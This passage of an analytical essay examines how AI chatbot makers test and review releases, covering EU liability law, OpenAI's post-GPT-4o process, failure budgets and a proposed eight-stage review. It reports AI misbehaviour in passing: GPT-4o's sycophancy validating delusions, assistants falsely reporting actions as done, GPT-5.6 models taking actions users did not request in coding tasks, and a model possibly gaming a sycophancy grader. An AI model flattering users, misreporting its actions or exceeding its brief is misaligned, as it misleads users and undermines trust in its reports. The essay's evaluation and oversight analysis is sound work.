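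The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If a home assistant falsely reports that it has turned on the heating and the pipes freeze, the owner may have a claim for the damage. If an airline's chatbot falsely confirms a refund, the traveller would have to rely on other laws, such as contract law.

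Liability is less clear when a wrong answer causes the harm. The Directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

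A company whose chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of fever syrup could argue that its case is the same. The parent could reply that a newspaper carries advice someone else wrote, while a chatbot is software built to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The parent's argument seems stronger the more the company promotes its product for health questions, but courts have not yet settled the question.

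The Directive could still encourage better testing. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Internal test results might therefore become public without a leak. A company can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Microsoft's similar claim about Bing Chat's long conversations would probably not have convinced a judge. A company also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

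Disclosure may discourage testing, because a company that never looks for a fault has no embarrassing results to hand over. But ignorance of a fault is a poor defence under this Directive, since the injured person does not have to prove that the company knew about it.

### Should governments require quality tests?

The best argument for mandatory tests is that competition corrects faults best when customers can see them, as with Siri's slow timers. Customers who can't recognize wrong facts can't choose the chatbot that makes fewer errors, and a sycophantic chatbot may even attract them.

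Liability also misses many everyday failures because the harm to each person is small. Someone who loses an hour driving to a closed shop will not sue, so the company pays nothing even if a million people each lose an hour.

A compulsory test could delay improvements. Suppose a product gives 100 million answers a day, and a new version would reduce wrong answers from 6% to 4%. Waiting 30 days for approval would cause 60 million additional wrong answers. The delay would be worthwhile only if the review often stopped worse versions. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* also warns against stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

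Regulators would also struggle to choose test questions for a general chatbot, and companies would train their models to do well on the chosen questions. Under a lenient pass rate like the one in China's standard, a product can get official approval while failing one question in ten. If every change to a system prompt required a new test, companies might put off small fixes.

A general quality exam for chatbots therefore seems unwise, at least for now. Compulsory tests are much easier to justify where a wrong answer can do serious harm, experts largely agree on the right answer, and users can't easily check what they're told. Medical emergencies are a good example, and Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health shows that a useful test can be small.

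A government could require companies that promote health chatbots to run such a test before launch and publish the results for emergencies separately. It would not have to set a pass mark at first. Journalists and doctors could compare the products, which would help competition, and courts would have a record of what each company knew. Someone outside the companies should write the questions, since the companies could choose easy ones. The question writers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

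## What a staged release review should check, and when it should stop a launch

The law mostly lets the maker of a general chatbot decide how to test it on ordinary requests and which results should stop a launch. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it makes these decisions. It has since added useful tests, but outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would stop a release. A review with stopping rules written in advance would make this clearer and might have prevented several well-known failures, but it would also delay some good products.

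### What OpenAI changed after GPT-4o

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B test looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, explain the known limitations of both small and large updates, and in some cases let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try a version and comment on it before launch.

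OpenAI soon began testing for sycophancy. It reported results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how it tested the model it released that August. On a fixed set of messages that might invite flattery, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

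The check during the A/B tests was an improvement because OpenAI measured sycophancy directly instead of relying only on whether users liked the answers. But a 69% fall doesn't show how common sycophancy still was. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If a similar grader produced the test results, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that this grader detects.

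In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance, alongside work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations in which the user's messages depend on the model's replies. Such conversations can reveal harmful attachment that develops slowly, which tests of single replies would miss.

OpenAI was still working on sycophancy in 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that OpenAI shipped a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, four weeks after its release, and that one of OpenAI's research leads described the new version as better on sycophancy and factual accuracy. The system card for the models that replaced it in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives results for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may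 still run the sycophancy test without publishing the score.

#### A bad result that did not stop a launch

OpenAI found that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those August models, broke company policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous model. But OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable replies in tests on real users. It launched the model and said it would investigate why the results differed afterwards.

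As it had with GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from users than to a warning. Its evidence was better this time, because it looked for bad replies during the online test. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the threefold increase might not appear in ordinary use.

However, conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI did not report the size of the online test alongside this result. Suppose the old model broke the policy in 1 in 10,000 replies and the new model did so three times as often. A test with 20,000 replies from each would typically find two bad replies from the old model and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On such a serious subject, it would have been safer to explain the disagreement before the launch.

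OpenAI did at least publish the result. It also disclosed a fault in the GPT-5.6 models it released in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that these models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, for instance by taking actions nobody had asked for, though this remained rare. Such disclosure helps users decide how far to trust a model, but it also shows that OpenAI will launch a model with a known regression in its behaviour.

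OpenAI's clearest new blocking criterion applies to use inside the company. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that before staff could use the model widely for coding, it had to go through a period of restricted use and pass alignment evaluations, which test whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI introduced these rules because the model could carry out cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence that the company would hold back a chatbot for flattering people or getting facts wrong.

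#### Who tries a new version first

In 2024, OpenAI planned to release ChatGPT's Advanced Voice feature first as a limited alpha, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI to make GPT-4o Advanced Voice available* reported. Its recent early releases have mostly gone to organizations. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* explains that the preview was limited to a small group of trusted partners and was not available in ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra also went to selected organizations first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

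These are staged rollouts, but a company's programmers are unlikely to ask a model for personal advice, such as whether to leave their husband. It is unclear whether OpenAI has offered ordinary ChatGPT users the alpha phase it described. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether OpenAI now gives testers' doubts more weight. OpenAI could show this by publishing testers' main objections to a model, along with the company's replies.

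### Proposals for stricter rules

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes that a company set a "failure budget" before it chooses a model. The budget is 1 failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as medical triage, 5 for customer-facing products, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three, and a minor one as half. Legal and compliance staff help choose the budget, because how much failure to accept is not just a technical question.

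It makes sense to set the limit first, since a company that already has a product and a launch date will be tempted to find its results acceptable. But these limits are too loose for a popular consumer product. A customer service chatbot could have a critical failure in 1 of every 600 requests and stay within its budget. At a million requests a day, that would be almost 1,700 critical failures. Bajaj's example makes the budget look stricter than it is. It shows two serious failures in 100,000 credit requests using up half the budget, but by the paper's formula they use only 5%.

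A budget also counts only detected failures. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning no alarm went off and people found out through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share could be higher, because public records don't include silent failures that nobody noticed.

Good scores in some areas can also hide a bad one. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores an AI assistant from 0 to 100 on its behaviour, its operating context (instructions, tools and background information), its compliance with rules, and the company's control over it. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Certain findings, such as a critical safety failure, are "hard blocks" that prevent release whatever the other scores are. Missing evidence also prevents release.

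One healthcare assistant in Bousetouane's experiment shows why a release review needs more than an average score. The assistant scored 52 for behaviour and 92 or 93 in the other areas. Its ordinary average was 82, and its geometric mean was still 80. Its rating on the index was "ready with caveats", but the assistant failed a separate test.

The experiment can't show how much the hard blocks help. It covered only 12 combinations of model, context and subject, and all six that triggered a block already had scores too low for release. Bousetouane also works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index. Hard blocks are still sound in principle, because one dangerous answer about medicine isn't offset by many correct answers about opening hours.

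The results also support testing the finished product. A mid-sized model with good instructions, tools and safeguards failed on 0.54% of the test's deliberately difficult turns, while a stronger model with poor ones failed on 48.98%.

### A review in eight stages

The table combines limits set in advance and hard blocks with tests based on earlier failures. It is a proposal with no track record of its own. The "release reviewer" is a senior employee who does not report to the product team and whose pay does not depend on the launch date or usage.

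| Stage | Failure it catches | Evidence needed | Stop if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended uses | A common use that nobody planned to test | A list of expected uses, with a maximum failure rate for each | A common or high-stakes use has no test or no limit | Product lead proposes limits; release reviewer approves them |
| 2. Basic tasks compared with the product being replaced | Regressions, including slower responses | The same tasks on both products and every type of device, with checks of what actually happened | The new product is clearly less reliable or slower at a basic task | Release reviewer |
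| 3. Representative sample | Common everyday failures | Answers to randomly chosen real requests, checked against reliable sources | The number of failures reaches a cut-off set in advance | Release reviewer |
| 4. Everyday high-stakes questions | Rarer answers that could do serious harm | Ordinary questions written by doctors or other specialists, asked repeatedly in several wordings | A dangerous answer appears and the company has not fixed its cause | Specialist in the subject |
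| 5. Hands-on use with written objections | Faults that no score measures | Each objection in writing, with examples and a reply | A serious objection has no convincing reply | Release reviewer, after hearing the tester |
| 6. Small opt-in release | Faults that appear only in daily life or after long use | Volunteers' reports, checks of random answers, and reasons for leaving | A new serious fault appears, or a known one exceeds its limit | Release reviewer |
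| 7. Staged rollout | Rarer faults, and those limited to certain users or devices | Counts of known faults and a review of complaints, after a fixed wait | A fault exceeds its limit, or a credible report of serious harm arrives | Staff on duty can stop it; release reviewer decides whether to resume |
| 8. Comparison of forecast with outcome | Tests that predict badly | Failure rates forecast before launch and measured the same way afterwards | The real rate exceeds the limit; roll back. If a test was badly wrong, repair it before the next launch | Release reviewer |

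Stage 2 needs an exception for optional products like Siri AI, as long as users can easily keep the old version and the company tells them what got worse.

Stages 3 and 4 are separate because random samples and targeted tests find different faults, as OpenAI also notes. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomes OpenAI's shift towards performance on real traffic, since a hateful reply matters less if it appears only when someone works hard to get it. But a dangerous reply to an innocent medical question matters even if people rarely ask that question.

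The rule for stage 4 is strict. Almost any chatbot will give a dangerous answer after enough attempts, so a company can't delay the launch until it is certain that none remain. But it can fix the cause of each dangerous answer it finds and test the fix on new questions. If it can't fix the cause, it can have the product refer people who ask about that subject to a doctor or an official website.

Written objections make it harder for managers to dismiss a tester's unease as a matter of taste. A tester who thinks a chatbot flatters people should save five examples, and someone else should check whether the problem appears in other conversations. Over several launches, the company would also learn how often its testers are right.

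The review also needs a release reviewer with the authority to stop a launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that management approved the GPT-4o update over the testers' concerns to prioritize engagement. OpenAI describes the decision more mildly, as trust in positive signals from users. Under either account, the same people could weigh the update's popularity against the doubts about it and choose to launch. A chief executive could still overrule the release reviewer, but should have to sign a written explanation that the board can read.

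A small opt-in release can be simple. *ChatGPT Edu Feature Tester*, from California State University, Chico, describes one in which volunteers may get new ChatGPT features before the rest of the campus. The university may ask them to use a feature in realistic situations and report anything unexpected. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so a consumer company should also pay some less interested people to take part.

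For the final comparison, the company should record its forecasts in advance, as Williams and colleagues did, and keep its measurement method the same. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation too much. A company that wants to improve its method can run the old version alongside the new one for one more launch.

### How many answers to review

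Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen answers include no harmful ones is (1,999/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, so a review of that size would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 20,000 answers should include about ten harmful ones, and the chance that it includes none is about 1 in 22,000. At one minute per answer, ten people could review all 20,000 in about a week.

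The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize the fault every time they see it. If they recognize it half the time, a review of 1,000 answers has a 78% chance of missing it, and a review of 20,000 has less than a 1% chance. But if they recognize it only one time in ten, even the larger review has a 37% chance of missing it. If they don't regard the behaviour as a fault at all, they will miss it however many answers they read.

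Human reviewers overlook errors. When OpenAI had people check the factual claims in GPT-5's answers, they agreed with OpenAI's automated grader 75% of the time. OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader tended to find more of the real errors. A company can test its reviewers by mixing known bad answers into the ones they review and counting how many they catch.

The company also has to decide how many harmful answers should stop the launch. If it permits at most 1 in 2,000, it could review 20,000 answers and stop the launch if ten or more are harmful. A version with half the permitted rate would then be stopped about 3% of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate would pass about 0.5% of the time. No cut-off works well with only 1,000 answers, because the better version would produce no harmful answers in 78% of reviews and the worse one would produce none in 37%.

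### What the review might have caught

The judgements below are inferences made with hindsight. Designing a test for advice to eat rocks is easy after a search engine has given that advice, and a review that does well on four famous cases may do worse on the next one.

For GPT-4o, the written objections would probably have mattered most, because someone could have confirmed the flattery in an afternoon by showing the model a few foolish business plans. A comparison with the old version would have helped less, because that version was sycophantic too. The review of random answers might also have missed the flattery, since OpenAI was not yet grading for sycophancy. If OpenAI had still released the update, waiting several days after giving it to a small group would have kept it from most users.

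The review would have been less likely to catch the bad answers in AI Overviews, because few people ask how many rocks to eat and a question about cheese sliding off pizza does not seem high-stakes. The best chance of catching them was in the first stage, if someone at Google had listed jokes and satire among the sources the product would have to handle. A small release might not have helped, since Google had already tried the feature on a share of live searches, but a slower rollout would have shown the first bad answers to fewer people.

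The Washington Post's podcasts are the easiest case to judge, because testers had failed at least 68% of the scripts and almost any limit set in advance would have stopped the launch. Some of those scripts had only small faults, but a rule blocking release over invented quotations would have applied however minor the other faults were. The Post might still have ignored such a rule, since its product team had seen the results and recommended the release anyway.

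For Gemini for Home, the comparison of basic tasks would probably have revealed the slow timers. It could also have caught the false reports from watches if testers had used a watch and looked at the lamp. Rare faults take many repetitions to find. If one sleep timer in 500 failed to start, a test would need about 1,500 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Google may have known about some of these faults before launch, in which case it needed a stopping rule more than another test. It could still adopt one by keeping Assistant available until Gemini handles the basic tasks at least as well.

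### Should companies release early and learn from users?

The main argument for early release is that people use products in ways their makers don't expect. OpenAI says it can't predict every problem and that real use helps it spot subtle ones, such as changes in tone. It cites the fact that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A company can also quickly reverse a launch that goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day.

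Waiting also keeps improvements from users. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by about 60% on OpenAI's difficult prompts, so a long delay over its self-harm results would have left people with more wrong answers on other subjects. OpenAI made a similar complaint when a government access process delayed GPT-5.6, saying that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users" (TechRadar, *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch*).

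The main objection is that the company learns from failures that harm users, who often haven't agreed to take part. A rollback improves future answers, but it can't recover a deleted file or undo a decision based on bad advice. It also helps only after the company has noticed the fault. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes The New York Times as reporting that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, so wide use alone did not reveal the problem.

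The rollback did not end the problem with GPT-4o. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT only in February 2026. It was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

Some failures are also already known before release, as with the Post's scripts and GPT-4o's flattery. Early release can be a good way to find unknown faults, but that is a poor reason to launch a product with serious problems the company already knows about.

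A company can usually find even unknown faults without releasing a new version to all its users. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a fault in 1 of 2,000 messages would have occurred 1.3 million times a day with everyone on the new version and 13,000 times with 1% of users on it. Those 13,000 cases are still enough for a company to find the fault if it looks. At the same volume, a fault in 1 of 10 million messages would appear two or three times a day in the smaller group. A large company can therefore learn most of what it would learn from a full release while exposing a hundredth as many people. A small company has fewer messages and may have to wait longer or include a larger share of its users.

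### Delay and false alarms

A team can shorten the eight-stage review by having different people work at the same time to compare basic tasks, check random answers, ask high-stakes questions and try the product by hand. The opt-in release and the waits between rollout groups take longer, because some problems appear only after a while.

Small changes could skip the opt-in release but should still get some review. Anthropic made Claude Code worse with one line in a system prompt, and OpenAI concluded after GPT-4o that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A program can repeat the basic tasks and score a random sample after every change, even overnight. An urgent repair can go out before a full review, but the company should check it soon afterwards. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, waiting for a full review would have been foolish.

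More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of eight stages wrongly stopped 5% of good versions, and these errors were independent, about a third of good versions would be stopped at least once. Tests that cover many categories have the same problem. In its forecasts for GPT-5.6, OpenAI set a threshold that allowed up to a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, and it did not correct for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 65%.

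A company can repeat a doubtful test on a fresh random sample. This reduces the chance of a false alarm in a single category from 10% to 1%. But a real fault may not show up again, so a single dangerous answer should stop the launch until someone has investigated it.

The size of a change also matters. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more sexual content that broke its rules, but it accepted the increase, which was from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. A 40% rise in invented medicine doses would be much harder to accept, even from an equally low rate, so the limits in stage 1 should depend on the harm each failure could do.

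Companies naturally look for mistakes when a bad score could stop a launch, but they should check an unexpectedly good score just as carefully. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's published health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

### Tests that fit only the last incident

After a public failure, a company usually adds a test for it. This is worth doing, but the next failure may be quite different. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former OpenAI employee, agrees that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but also asks what such tests would have shown and whether the company had fixed ChatGPT.

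Old failures are useful as test questions. OpenAI has built a test set from conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier models, and it can use the set to check whether those errors return. But the set contains only errors that users noticed, and a new model may make different ones.

A company can also overcorrect one fault and create the opposite one, as Google did when it tried to make Gemini's pictures more varied. Each new test should therefore be paired with a test for the opposite fault. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured both how safely the model handled harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. A sycophancy test similarly needs to be paired with a test for unwarranted criticism, since a chatbot could get a perfect score on the first by criticizing every plan, including the good ones.

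Some of the review should have no fixed questions. Hands-on testers should have time to use the product for their own errands, and some reviewers should read random answers without a checklist. When a fault still reaches the public, the company should find out which stage could have caught it and add a test for that whole category of fault. After the glue answer, for example, Google needed to test many subjects where a joke could be mistaken for advice, not just pizza.
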